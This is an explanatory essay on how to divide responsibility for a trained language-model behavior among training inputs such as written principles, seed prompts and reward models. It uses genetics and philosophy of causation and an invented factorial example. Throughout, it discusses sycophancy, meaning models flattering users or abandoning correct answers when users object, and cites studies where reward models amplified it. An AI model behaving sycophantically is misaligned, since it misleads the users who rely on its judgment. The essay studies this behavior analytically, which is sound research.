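# Apportioning responsibility for a trained behavior among inputs that were all needed to produce it

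## How several training inputs together produce one behavior

Apportioning responsibility for a trained behavior means dividing the credit or blame for something a language model does among the inputs to its training. A language model is a program that generates text. Its habits, such as how often it refuses requests or flatters users, come from training rather than from rules that programmers code by hand. A *training input* is anything that people or models supply to training and that an investigator could vary. Examples include a large collection of text, written rules, sample requests, filters that discard bad examples, and models that score other models' output. Responsibility is easy to assign when one input is enough to produce a habit. But many habits appear only when several inputs are combined, and then it is unclear what share of the responsibility belongs to each, or whether "share"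 has a fixed meaning. Experiments can settle part of this, but the rest depends on what the investigator chooses to compare and how he or she divides an effect that no input produces by itself.

### From base model to assistant

Training has two phases. In pre-training, developers train a model on large amounts of varied data to produce what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a *base model*, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave consistently as an assistant. In post-training, they adapt the base model to its use, increasingly with synthetic data. Nathan Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from his course on post-training, defines synthetic data as training data that another AI model helped generate. The earliest documented large-scale case he names is a method from the AI company Anthropic, described in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022),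 for training a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. Current pipelines have added steps to that method, but its outline is still recognizable.

A pipeline of this kind starts from *seed prompts*, the requests from which it generates synthetic examples. Bai and colleagues had 42,496 that crowdworkers had written while trying to bait a model into harmful answers, and a pretrained model produced another 140,335 after being shown a few as examples. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) also combined handwritten and generated prompts to train models into eleven personas, one of them sycophantic. They wrote several prompts for each trait and had a model extend the list. Sometimes people write only the procedure that generates the prompts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on an open model from NVIDIA, describes search questions made by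 taking random walks of four to eight steps through a public database of facts and having a model reword the results as riddles.

Next, a model answers the prompts. The base model can do this itself, which is the simplest arrangement, but Bai and colleagues used an assistant trained only to be helpful, and its first answers to the baiting prompts were typically harmful. The pipeline then revised these answers using *principles*, which are written rules for generating, revising or grading examples. The researchers wrote sixteen for this stage. For each answer, the pipeline drew one at random, the model critiqued its answer against that principle and revised it, and the cycle ran four times. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model, adjusting its weights to make the revised answers more probable. People had supplied the rules, a few worked examples and many of the prompts, while a model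 had generated every answer that the base model learned to imitate.

A rule can also apply before any answer exists. In the safety data for Nemotron 3 Super, classifiers assign each prompt a type of response, such as a refusal with a short explanation or a reply to the harmless part of the request, and a model then writes reasoning and an answer of that type. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that its model Claude uses the company's constitution, now a long prose document, to construct conversations, responses and rankings of responses for training. The company drafted it with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, so models also contributed to the written rules.

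A *filter*, which may be a rule or a model, determines which generated examples go into training. People usually set the criterion and a model applies it. The Nemotron team used a content-moderation classifier to remove responses flagged as unsafe. For customer-service data, the team simulated sixteen conversations per scenario, kept the successful ones, and dropped any scenario in which all sixteen succeeded or all sixteen failed. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) compares a filter for hallucinated content with one for low reward scores and finds that they reject largely different examples, so neither can replace the other. According to the same paper, none of the major software libraries for this work keeps an explicit record linking each generated example to its source. Without such a record, it is harder to trace a habit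 to its origin.

Reinforcement learning comes after fine-tuning. The model generates new responses, a *reward model* scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons between pairs of answers. People made the 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, and a language model made the 182,831 for harmlessness, prompted with one of sixteen principles for each comparison. The Nemotron team also used a reward model that follows principles, but started it from another company's open model and trained it on human preference data.

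Cost explains much of the move away from human judges. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at one to ten dollars or more, and that of a model comparison at under a cent. He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while model judgments are consistent but can bias the data systematically. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) provides some evidence of such bias in the reward step. In one experiment, a separately trained reward model picked among a model's candidate answers, and fine-tuning on those picks could suppress some faults while systematically amplifying sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy.

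The list of inputs gets longer the further back one looks. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took their nine million examples from 17 public datasets, without commissioning new human annotation or generating fine-tuning responses themselves. But several of those datasets contained text from other developers' models, including DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Qwen, so whoever trained those models also contributed to the result.

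### Words for joint causes

In *Lecture 13* of the same course, Lambert calls a constitution a training input and the model's final behavior an emergent result of running the pipeline over it. In one example, Bai and colleagues found that when they continued reinforcement learning for too long, their models became overly harsh with some users and added stock reassurance to most answers to baiting prompts ("you are valid, valued, and cared for"). They attributed this to over-training against the reward model, but rewording the principles to discourage over-reaction also seemed to help. So the fault lay in the amount of training, the reward model, the wording, or some combination of these. Separating these possibilities takes a few terms more specific than "the cause."

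An input is *necessary* for a behavior if the behavior does not occur without it. If a model can answer in Welsh only because its pre-training text included Welsh, that text is necessary. An input is *sufficient* if adding it to the existing pipeline is enough to produce the behavior. For example, a reward model that scores responses by length alone might produce long answers whatever the principles are. Inputs are *jointly necessary* when removing any one of them removes the behavior. Suppose a model gives out helpline numbers only because the seed prompts mention self-harm, a principle calls for helplines, and the filter lets such answers through. Removing any of these would end the behavior.

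Effects are *additive* when the joint effect equals the sum of the separate ones. If a principle raises the rate of apologies by 3 points and a set of seed prompts raises it by 2, additive effects would raise it by 5 when both are used. An *interaction* occurs when the effect of one input depends on whether another is present. For example, Chang and colleagues report that training on instruction following produced larger gains after reinforcement learning on reasoning than directly after fine-tuning.

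Training inputs can be expected to interact in pipelines like these, because reinforcement learning works on what the model already produces. A reward model cannot raise the probability of a kind of response that never appears among the samples it scores. Bai and colleagues said a main purpose of their fine-tuning stage was to shift the distribution of responses so that reinforcement learning would need less exploration. For the same reason, in most stages Chang and colleagues discarded prompts that their model never solved. A reward model's effect on behavior therefore depends on the principles and prompts that came before it.

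*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows how strong the dependence can be. Blank and colleagues measured sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects, during the training of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters. The rate was 12 percent after fine-tuning and rose to 32 percent after direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses to make the "chosen" one more likely and the "rejected" one less likely. In about half the pairs, a large Qwen model had written the chosen response and a small one the rejected response. Training on only this type of pair gave a rate of 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

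The prompts and the two models that wrote the responses were the same in both runs, so the swap is good evidence that the pairing matters. But the pairing did not account for the whole increase by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the full dataset, without the rejected ones, reproduced less than half of the increase. The effects of different parts of the data were also not additive. One large part of the dataset produced less than half of the full increase by itself and another produced more than all of it, so the separate effects sum to more than the joint one. The pairs contained no overt example of a model caving in to a user, so a person looking for the cause would not have found it by reading them.

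### An invented case: praise for a user's plan

The figures in this example are invented. A company trains an assistant and notices that it praises users' plans more than they deserve. For example, when a user proposes mortgaging the house to open a third ice-cream shop in a small town, the assistant calls the idea inspired. The company measures the *behavior rate*, the share of test responses that show the behavior, and finds that it is 50 percent.

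The base model and the filter stay fixed throughout. Three inputs vary, and each has a *contrast*, the specific alternative that takes its place when it is absent:

- P is the principle "be encouraging". Its contrast is the absence of any such principle.
- S is a set of seed prompts in which users share their own work. Its contrast is a set of general prompts.
- R is a reward model that favors warmth. Its contrast is a reward model trained on accuracy only.

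The company trains one model for each combination and runs the same test on all eight.

| Inputs present | Behavior rate (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| P | 4 |
| S | 3 |
| R | 8 |
| P and S | 7 |
| P and R | 14 |
| S and R | 12 |
| P, S and R | 50 |

The rate rises 48 points, from 2 percent with none of the three inputs to 50 percent with all of them. P alone raises the rate by 2 points, S alone by 1 and R alone by 6, for a total of 9. If the effects were additive, the full pipeline would therefore give 11 percent. The other 39 points arise only when inputs are combined, and most of them only when all three are present.

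A model might learn to praise users' plans through a combination of a principle that encourages cheerfulness, seed prompts in which users share their plans, and a reward model that favors warmth. If the seed prompts were general, the principle would produce cheerful answers about recipes and train times, where there is little of the user's own to praise. Without the principle, the model would learn to discuss users' plans soberly. Only the principle and the prompts together make warm verdicts on those plans one of the model's usual responses, which training with the reward model can then make more frequent.

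The yes-or-no terms fit these figures less easily, because the company must choose the rate at which the behavior counts as occurring, and that choice changes which inputs are necessary even though the eight models stay the same. If the threshold is 20 percent, P, S and R are jointly necessary, since the rate is 12 percent without P, 14 percent without S and 7 percent without R. At 10 percent, only R is necessary, and adding either P or S to it is enough. At 5 percent, no single input is necessary, because R alone reaches 8 percent and P and S together reach 7 percent.

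With only one of the three inputs present, the rate of the behavior is 4 percent for the principle, 3 percent for the seed prompts, and 8 percent for the reward model. Removing any one of the three leaves a rate of 14 percent or less. This makes it hard to say which input caused the behavior, because whoever contributed an input can point to its low rate alone, and a colleague can reply, just as correctly, that the rate would have been lower without it.

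## Stating what the question asks

Asking what an input does by itself is different from asking what would happen without it. Neither answer gives the input's share of the 48-point rise, and there may be no such share. Geneticists and philosophers of science have argued over the same ambiguity since at least the 1970s, mostly in debates about whether traits such as height or intelligence depend more on genes or environment. Their distinctions apply to training with few changes.

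### Contribution and difference made

*Apportioning causal responsibility*, by the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010, reprinting a 1988 essay), distinguishes how much a cause contributed to an effect from how much difference it made. Sober begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law of gravity gives one force and Coulomb's law gives the other. The forces are in the same units and add up to the total, so if gravity supplies 6 units of a 10-unit acceleration and electricity supplies the other 4 in the same direction, gravity has contributed 60 percent. A physicist can work this out from the particle and the forces on it. Such an answer is *local*, meaning that it doesn't depend on a comparison with other cases.

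In another of Sober's examples, Jane's height depends on her genes and her environment. No law gives the number of inches her genes produce by themselves, since without any environment they would produce none. To show what is missing, Sober imagines a different biology in which people grow by accumulating "height particles" from their genes and their environment. Counting Jane's particles from each source would then show how much each had contributed. The particles would be a *common currency*, a unit in which every cause contributes to the effect, and Sober claims that questions about contribution need one.

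The geneticist Richard Lewontin makes a similar point about building a wall in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two men lay bricks, counting each man's bricks is a fair measure of his contribution, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks would be absurd.

Asking which factor made more difference requires a list of alternatives, but not a common unit for the factors' contributions. Sober uses the example of a cannon, whose angle and muzzle velocity together determine how far the ball flies. Without air resistance, the distance is v² sin(2θ)/g, where v is the muzzle velocity, θ the angle and g the acceleration due to gravity. Neither factor produces any distance by itself, so it makes no sense to ask how many meters of a shot came from the angle. A gunner can still ask which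 factor would have changed the distance more, but the answer depends on the alternatives. A cannon that fires at 100 meters per second and 15 degrees reaches about 510 meters. If the alternatives were 45 degrees or 110 meters per second, the angle matters more, because changing only the angle gives 1,020 meters and changing only the velocity gives 617. If they were 20 degrees or 150 meters per second, the velocity matters more, because the distances are then 656 and 1,148 meters.

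Sober argues that additivity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a local answer, so the particle does not have one merely because forces add up. To see why additivity is unnecessary, suppose that Jane's genes deliver more height particles when she eats well. Genes and diet then interact, but we can still count the particles that came from each.

Invented figures in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott 2006) show why additivity is also insufficient. The figures are heights of corn plants for three strains and three fertilizers. With the same fertilizer, the best strain always grows 10 centimeters taller than the worst. With the same strain, the best fertilizer always adds 60 centimeters compared with the worst. The effects are therefore additive, and together they explain the 70-centimeter difference between the tallest plant, at 145 centimeters, and the shortest,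 at 75. But the shortest plant also needed both genes and an environment to reach 75 centimeters, and the table gives no way to divide that height between them.

### Looking for a common currency in training

If training were made up of units that each came from one input, an investigator could count each input's contribution within a single run. One candidate for such a unit is the gradient update, the small change that training makes to a model's weights after each batch of examples. The final weights equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates, so an investigator could group the updates by the examples that produced them and total each group.

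This works only for inputs that supply their own examples, which P, S and R do not. Every fine-tuning example depends on both S and P, and every update in reinforcement learning depends on R as well, so no update can be attributed to P alone.

Even for separate datasets, how much each one changes the weights does not determine how much it changes behavior. Two updates of the same size can affect the rate of praise by very different amounts, and some updates undo others. For example, one part of the Olmo 3 preference data produced more sycophancy alone than the full dataset did, yet counting updates would have attributed only some of the effect to that part.

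Loss reduction is a candidate in units closer to behavior. *Loss* is a number that measures how improbable a model finds a given text, and training lowers it. An investigator could collect a set of flattering answers and record how far the model's loss on them falls with each update. If L₀ is the loss at the start and Lₙ the loss after n updates, then:

L₀ − Lₙ = (L₀ − L₁) + (L₁ − L₂) + … + (Lₙ₋₁ − Lₙ)

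The entries always add up to the total, whether or not the inputs interact. But each entry is for an update, and P, S and R still act through the same updates.

Each entry also depends on the training that came before it. Suppose the company's assistant praises plans 7 percent of the time after fine-tuning with P and S, and 50 percent after reinforcement learning with R. In a running total, fine-tuning gets 5 points and reinforcement learning gets 43. If the model had been fine-tuned without P and S, the same reward model would have raised the rate only from 2 percent to 8. So the 43 points include an effect that P and S made possible.

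Loss has another weakness as a unit for measuring contributions, because equal drops in loss can change behavior by different amounts. The loss on flattering answers can fall for a long time while the model's usual reply still doesn't flatter the user, and then a small further drop can make flattery the usual reply. For inputs that shape the same examples, training is therefore more like Jane's growth than like the particle's acceleration.

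### Dividing the variation instead

Geneticists have no way to divide one person's height between genes and environment, so they have usually asked about differences between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes *heritability* as a measure of genetic influence on variation, and gives the example of two students, one 6′2″ and the other 4′2″. Suppose researchers cloned both students and raised each clone in the other student's environment. If each clone grew to the height of the student it came from, genes would account for the difference in height.

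Real studies cannot swap people's lives in this way, so they use the analysis of variance, a statistical method that divides the differences in a population among possible sources. As Lewontin sets it out, the method begins by splitting each person's deviation from the average:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Y is the person's height and μ is the population average. G is the average height of people with the same genes, and E is the average height of people in the same environment. GE is the interaction between the two, and e is whatever remains, such as measurement error. Heritability is the share of total variance that comes from G.

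Lewontin objected that G is an average over the environments a population lives in, and E is an average over the genotypes it contains. If either mix changes, the division of variance changes too. He describes two genotypes that do equally well on average over the full range of temperatures, although one does better in the cold and the other in the heat. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis would show a strong genetic effect and little interaction. A division of variance therefore holds only for the range of genotypes and environments in the sample, and it does not predict what a change to either would do. The exception is when the effects of genotype and environment are additive, because the difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment.

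Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, compare two invented plant genotypes in three environments. The first gives plants of 5, 10 and 15 units, and the second gives plants of 27, 20 and 13. Heritability is 0.503. Giving every plant the first genotype would cut the variance by 66.4 percent, and giving every plant the second would cut it by 34.2 percent. If heritability measured the effect of the genetic difference, the cut would be 50.3 percent in both cases.

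Neven Sesardić (2005), in *Making sense of heritability: how not to think about behavior genetics*, defends the opposing view, that measuring the separate contributions of heredity and environment to psychological differences is possible and useful. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, reviews Sesardić's earlier replies to Lewontin. Sesardić argues that a finding can be causal even if it holds in only one population, and that researchers can extend it to similar populations without assuming additivity. He also thinks that additivity is more common than Lewontin supposed and that heritability has practical uses, for example in identifying which factors matter in cancer.

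Oftedal accepts that a factor that makes a difference in one setting is a cause there. But she doubts that anyone can tell which environments are similar enough when a trait is complex, and she finds no empirical evidence in Sesardić's work that complex behavioral traits are usually additive. She also thinks Lewontin went too far in calling the method useless. He was attacking the use of heritability to decide whether spending on schools could raise intelligence, and a researcher who only wants to identify candidate causes of cancer needs much less from it.

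The same compromise seems right for training. Suppose a survey of many companies' assistants found more praise among those trained with a principle like P. That would be evidence, as Sesardić would say, that such principles matter in current pipelines, but it would not show what P does in an unusual pipeline. With S in place, P raises the rate from 12 to 50 percent under the warm reward model, but only from 3 to 7 percent under the accuracy-only one. If every company in the survey used R, reward models would explain none of the variation between assistants, even though replacing R in the full pipeline would lower the rate by 43 points.

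Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the *norm of reaction*, a table that gives the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. He thought this was impossible for complex human traits because researchers cannot test the same genotype in a variety of environments. But a company can train the same base model again with different inputs. The eight rates in the invented case are a small norm of reaction. His objection is easier to meet in training than in human genetics, at least for companies that can afford the runs.

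### How the contrast decides the answer

Northcott agrees with Lewontin about the analysis of variance but thinks that causes still have measurable strengths. He defines the strength of a cause as the level of the effect with the cause minus the level with a specific alternative, under the same background conditions. In Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, the formula is:

E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

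E is the level of the effect, C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is the alternative, and W is the background. An input's *removal effect* has this form. It is the change in the behavior rate when we replace the input with its contrast and keep the other inputs.

Changing the alternative that a cause is compared with can completely change the answer. For his tallest corn plant, Northcott first compares the genes with no genes, and the environment with interstellar space. The plant would not grow in either case, so the genes and the environment each have a strength of 145 centimeters. He then compares the plant's fertilizer and strain with the others the farmer could have used, which gives the fertilizer a strength of 45 centimeters and the strain 7.5 centimeters. He thinks people who call genes and environment inseparable are tacitly comparing both with total absence.

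Comparing specific alternatives also avoids a mistake that averages can cause. In another of Northcott's examples, a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old strain gets a yield of 4. A new greenhouse would raise it to 6 and a new strain would raise it to 8, but both together would lower it to 2. Averaged over the two greenhouses, the old and new strains both yield 5, so the analysis of variance assigns the strain no importance of its own, even though a farmer who can afford only one improvement should buy the new strain.

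Northcott uses his formula to argue against Sober's conclusion that different sciences apportion causal responsibility in different ways. In Sober's example, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands ready to shoot if Holmes does not. Holmes's shot seems important because it killed Moriarty, and unimportant because Moriarty would have died anyway. Northcott replies that the shot has a strength of 1 compared with nobody shooting and 0 compared with Watson shooting, so a single measure covers both intuitions.

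Northcott's measure works well for the difference a cause makes, but it does not divide the effect into shares. The corn plant is 145 centimeters tall, and its genes and environment each have a strength of 145 centimeters. Northcott sees no paradox, because their joint strength is also 145 centimeters. He is right, but this means the strengths are not parts of a total, so they cannot be used to determine how much of the plant's height came from its genes.

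In the invented case, the company must choose what would replace P, because that choice can change whether P or R looks more responsible. If nothing replaces P, the rate falls from 50 to 12 percent, so P's effect is 38 points. With the accuracy-only reward model, the rate falls to 7 percent, so R's effect is 43 points and R looks more responsible. But suppose the realistic alternative to P, "be encouraging", is "be candid", and a model trained with that principle instead praises plans 5 percent of the time. P's effect is then 45 points and P ranks above R, although the model under study is the same.

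Once the company has chosen a contrast, the facts determine the size of the effect, but they don't determine which contrast to choose. The relevant figure is 38 points if the company is considering deleting the principle, and 45 if it is rewriting its principles and the other draft is "be candid". A report that P accounts for 38 points is incomplete unless it adds "compared with no principle".

"No pretraining" is a poor contrast for a base model, although "no principle" is the obvious one for P. A network without pretraining produces nearly random text, so its rate of praise would be zero and pretraining would get credit for all 50 points. Pretraining would also get full credit for the assistant's refusals, apologies and limericks, so the result would not be specific to praise. The rest of the pipeline would also stop working, because a random network cannot answer a seed prompt or revise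 an answer according to a principle, and a reward model would have no warm answers to score higher. The background conditions would therefore change along with the input, which Northcott's formula rules out.

The psychologists Cheng and Novick (1992) use the example of a plane crash. Investigators are likely to name pilot error, wind shear or a broken component as the cause. They are unlikely to name gravity, which they would treat as a condition that enabled the crash. Pretraining is also an enabling condition when every model being compared has had it. But developers choose what to put in a corpus, whereas gravity is the same for all aircraft, so some inquiries should include pretraining.

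The remedy is to compare one form of pretraining with another. Lu and Bourrat treat genes this way. Every plant must have some genotype, so intervening on it means setting it to one of the available types. The company could pretrain a second model on the same corpus without, say, its advertising copy and motivational writing, and then apply P, S and R as before. This would isolate the effect of those texts but require another pretraining run. Using an existing base model would avoid that run, but the model would probably differ in size and design as well as in its corpus, and the result would not show which difference was responsible. If the second base model also ended up near 50 percent, the choice between the two would explain almost nothing about the praise, even though the assistant could not have praised anyone without pretraining.

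### Three tests of a well-posed question

Mathematicians, following Jacques Hadamard, call a problem *well-posed* if it has a solution, the solution is unique, and small changes in the data change the solution only slightly. By the same tests, a question about responsibility for a trained behavior is well-posed if it has exactly one answer, and slightly different test prompts or another training run with the same inputs would not overturn that answer. "Which input was responsible?" can be read in at least four ways, and some readings meet these tests better than others.

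Someone who wants to fix the assistant is asking what to change to remove the behavior. This question has an answer once the company specifies which changes it can make and what rate of the behavior it would accept. If it would accept anything below 20 percent, replacing any one of P, S and R is enough. Having three answers does little harm, because the company can pick the cheapest. The answers are also fairly stable, since all three changes would still work if another training run moved each rate by 2 points. Asking which change gives the lowest rate would produce a single answer, replacing P with "be candid", but a less stable one. That change gives a rate of 5 percent and replacing R gives 7 percent, so a shift of 2 points in each rate could reverse their order.

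The difference between two models is easy to explain when they differ in only one input. If one model has all three inputs and praises plans 50 percent of the time, and the other has the accuracy-only reward model in place of R and praises them 7 percent of the time, the change in reward model explains the 43-point difference. This is the only answer, and it would still hold if either rate changed slightly.

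Suppose instead that the second model has only S and a rate of 3 percent. P and R together then explain a difference of 47 points, which is still a unique answer, but how it divides between them depends on which is added first. Adding P to S raises the rate by 4 points, and then adding R raises it by 43. In the opposite order, R adds 9 points and P adds 38. The 47 points are enough to explain the difference, but assigning shares requires choosing between the two orders.

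Asking for each input's share of the behavior raises problems under all three tests. If "share" means contribution in Sober's sense, an answer exists only if the inputs have a common currency, and P, S and R do not seem to have one. If it means any division of the 48 points that adds up, there are infinitely many answers. The company could give each input 16 points. It could divide the points in proportion to what each input does alone, which gives 10.7 to P, 5.3 to S and 32 to R. Or it could divide them in proportion to the removal effects of 38, 36 and 43, which gives 15.6, 14.8 and 17.6. For the same eight models, R's share of the rise is two thirds under the second rule and little more than a third under the last.

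Choosing a rule makes the answer unique, but not necessarily stable. If S alone gave a rate of 4 percent rather than 3, division by separate effects would nearly double S's share of the responsibility, from 5.3 points to 9.6. The choice of prompts could be enough to cause that one-point change in the rate.

Philosophers disagree about whether such shares could reflect anything real. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) cite nine works that treat causation or causal contribution as a matter of degree, and note that some of the writers cited also consider it measurable. In *Causation comes in degrees*, Demirtas (2022) defends the view that causation is a matter of degree, but acknowledges that most contemporary accounts treat it as all-or-nothing. Even if he is right, someone dividing the 48 points would still need a reason to think a particular rule measures the right degrees.

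More training runs could not settle who should answer for the behavior. Strassfeld, in *Causal Comparisons*, considers whether courts could apportion legal responsibility by comparing causes, and he starts from the several meanings of calling one cause "more important" than another. A court or a company has to choose one of these meanings, and it may also care about facts missing from a table of behavior rates, such as who knew of the risk and whose job it was to check. Suppose the engineer who chose R had read a warning that it rewards flattery, while the writer of P had no reason to expect any harm. Many people would blame the engineer more, and would probably still do so after learning that "be candid" would have lowered the rate by 2 points more than replacing R.

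## Training a model for each combination of inputs

The eight behavior rates in the invented case come from a *factorial experiment*, which trains a model for every combination of present and absent inputs. This is the most direct way to learn how inputs work together. It is expensive, and two investigators with the same eight rates can still disagree about how strongly the inputs interact.

### From eight rates to seven terms

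For each of the eight combinations, the company reruns the pipeline from the first step that the change in inputs affects. To remove P, for example, it has to generate new answers without the principle, filter them, fine-tune the base model on them and repeat the reinforcement learning. If it deleted the principle but kept the answers it had shaped, most of P's influence would remain.

An *interaction term* is what remains of a combination's effect after subtracting the effects of all smaller combinations. The calculation starts from the 2 percent rate with none of the inputs and moves to progressively larger combinations.

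| Inputs | Calculation | Term (points) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4 − 2 | 2 |
| S | 3 − 2 | 1 |
| R | 8 − 2 | 6 |
| P and S | 7 − 2 − (2 + 1) | 2 |
| P and R | 14 − 2 − (2 + 6) | 4 |
| S and R | 12 − 2 − (1 + 6) | 3 |
| P, S and R | 50 − 2 − (2 + 1 + 6) − (2 + 4 + 3) | 30 |

The seven terms add up to the 48-point rise, and 30 of those points appear only when all three inputs are present. A company that had tested the inputs one at a time and in pairs would have predicted a rate of 20 percent for the full pipeline. The table does not show how many of the 30 points to attribute to P, S or R, because dividing an interaction term among inputs requires an additional rule.

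Statistics textbooks often define an input's effect differently, as its average over all settings of the other inputs. R adds 6 points alone, 10 with P, 9 with S and 43 with both, for an average of 17. The same calculation gives 12.5 for P and 11 for S. Each average uses all eight models, so an error in any one matters less. But R does not add 17 points in any actual pipeline, and Lewontin's warning about averages over a sampled range also applies here.

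### Interactions depend on the scale

Instead of measuring effects in points, the company could measure the factor by which each input multiplies the rate. P doubles it, S multiplies it by 1.5 and R multiplies it by 4. Without any interaction on this scale, S and R together would give 2 × 1.5 × 4 = 12 percent. This is the rate in the table, so their 3-point interaction disappears. P and R together would give 16 percent, but the actual rate is 14, so their interaction, which is positive in points, is negative in ratios.

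The three-way interaction survives the change. If the single inputs and the pairs explained everything on the multiplicative scale, the full pipeline would have a rate of:

(7 × 14 × 12 × 2) / (4 × 3 × 8) = 24.5 percent

The actual rate of 50 percent is about twice that. Ratios are awkward for high rates, since a rate of 60 percent can't double, so statisticians often use *odds*, the probability that a response shows the behavior divided by the probability that it doesn't. The same calculation with odds predicts 23 percent, so the three-way interaction is still large.

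However, some scales remove even this one. Suppose the company ranked the eight rates from 0 to 7, so that 2 percent became 0 and 50 percent became 7. S alone would then score 1, P alone 2 and R alone 4, and every combination would score the sum of its parts. This scale treats the step from 14 to 50 percent as equal to the step from 2 to 3 percent, so it is hard to imagine a good reason for using it. But that objection depends on what the company cares about, not on the eight rates. If the company wants to know how many users get unearned praise, it should use percentage points, because each one represents the same number of responses.

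If an input raises the rate in one pipeline and lowers it in another, no scale that keeps the rates in the same order can make the two effects equal. A reversal is therefore better evidence of an interaction than a difference in the size of the effects.

### Noise and cost

Two training runs with identical inputs can produce different behavior rates because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. A *random seed* is the number that fixes these details. Suppose rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points. The three-way term adds and subtracts eight rates, each with its own error, so its standard error is 3 × √8, or 8.5 points. If the company trains each combination with three seeds and averages the results, the standard error falls to 3 × √(8/3), or 4.9 points.

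A 30-point term stands out from this noise even with one seed, but the pairs do not. Their terms each combine four rates, which gives a standard error of 6 points with one seed and 3.5 with three, while the terms themselves are 2, 4 and 3 points. To estimate the 2-point term for P and S with a standard error of 1 point, the company would need 36 runs of each of four models, or 144 in all. A longer test would not solve the problem. It would measure each model more precisely, but the models would still differ from seed to seed. (A constant 3 points is also a simplification, since a rate of 2 percent has little room to fall.)

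Each additional input doubles the number of combinations. Five inputs require 32 training runs, or 96 with three seeds per combination, and ten inputs require 1,024 with only one seed each. Companies can afford this for small models and short fine-tuning runs, but they can hardly afford it for a full-sized assistant.

The usual way to reduce the number of training runs is a *fractional factorial design*, in which researchers train models for only a chosen subset of the combinations. This relies on high-order interactions, those among many inputs at once, being negligible. The smaller set of runs cannot separate these interactions from simpler effects, so any that exist are mixed into the estimates for single inputs or pairs.

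Jointly necessary inputs severely violate this assumption. The smallest useful design for P, S and R has four runs, which can be chosen in two standard ways. One is to train a model with no inputs and three models with two inputs each. Their rates are 2, 7, 14 and 12 percent, and an additive model fitted to them predicts 15.5 percent for the full pipeline, whose true rate is 50 percent. R's estimated average effect is 8.5 points. The other way is to train three models with one input each and one model with all three. R's estimated average effect is then 25.5 points, and the additive model predicts a rate of −17.5 percent with no inputs, which is impossible.

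The problem gets worse with more inputs. Suppose that five inputs are all needed for a 48-point rise and that any four of them do nothing. Only one of the 32 combinations shows the behavior, so half of all 16-run designs of this kind miss it. Even in the full experiment, the standard averages give all 31 effects, from those of single inputs to the five-way interaction, a value of exactly 3 points. A design that discards the high-order interactions therefore discards terms as large as those it keeps. A company that already knows which combination produces the behavior would do better to spend a small budget on that combination and the ones most like it.

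### Two base models crossed with two instruction datasets

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) ran a factorial experiment to find out whether models' cognitive biases come from pretraining, fine-tuning data, or chance. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgment, such as *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate toward it. The researchers considered pretraining one model on several corpora, but this was too costly. Instead, they fine-tuned two existing base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two *instruction datasets*, which are collections of requests with suitable answers. Tulu-2 consists of conversations, while Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-turn format. They used three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which produced 12 fine-tuned models.

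The researchers tested every model for 32 biases by comparing its answers to a neutral prompt and to a version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the triggering version starts by asking whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 percent of a budget. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no systematic bias and a negative score means a shift in the opposite direction from the human bias.

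The random seed affected some biases more than others. For status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. On average, bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than did scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

To compare the two sources of bias, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a list of numbers and looked for models with similar lists. They grouped the models by base model and, separately, by instruction dataset, then measured how well each grouping fitted. One measure was the *silhouette score*, which is near 1 when models closely resemble their own group and differ from the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap. For comparison, they included random groups and the groups found by K-means, an algorithm that looks for clusters without using information about how the models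 were trained.

| Grouping | One score per bias | One score per test scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |

Grouping the models by base model scored better than grouping them by instruction dataset on all five measures of cluster quality. For example, the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them was 2.75 by base model and 1.65 by dataset. K-means clustering recovered the base models with only two exceptions. The last column of the table comes from a check on six models that other teams had already fine-tuned on Tulu-2 or another dataset, ShareGPT. Three of these were based on Llama2-7B and three on Mistral-7B.

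Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases are "mainly shaped by pretraining." Their ranking seems right for the models they compared, but "mainly" is harder to defend. All the silhouette scores are close to 0, so even models with the same base differ a great deal. The clustering also compares only the two groupings, so it doesn't show interactions. The published scores for individual biases do. The following averages over three seeds show three quite different patterns.

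| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
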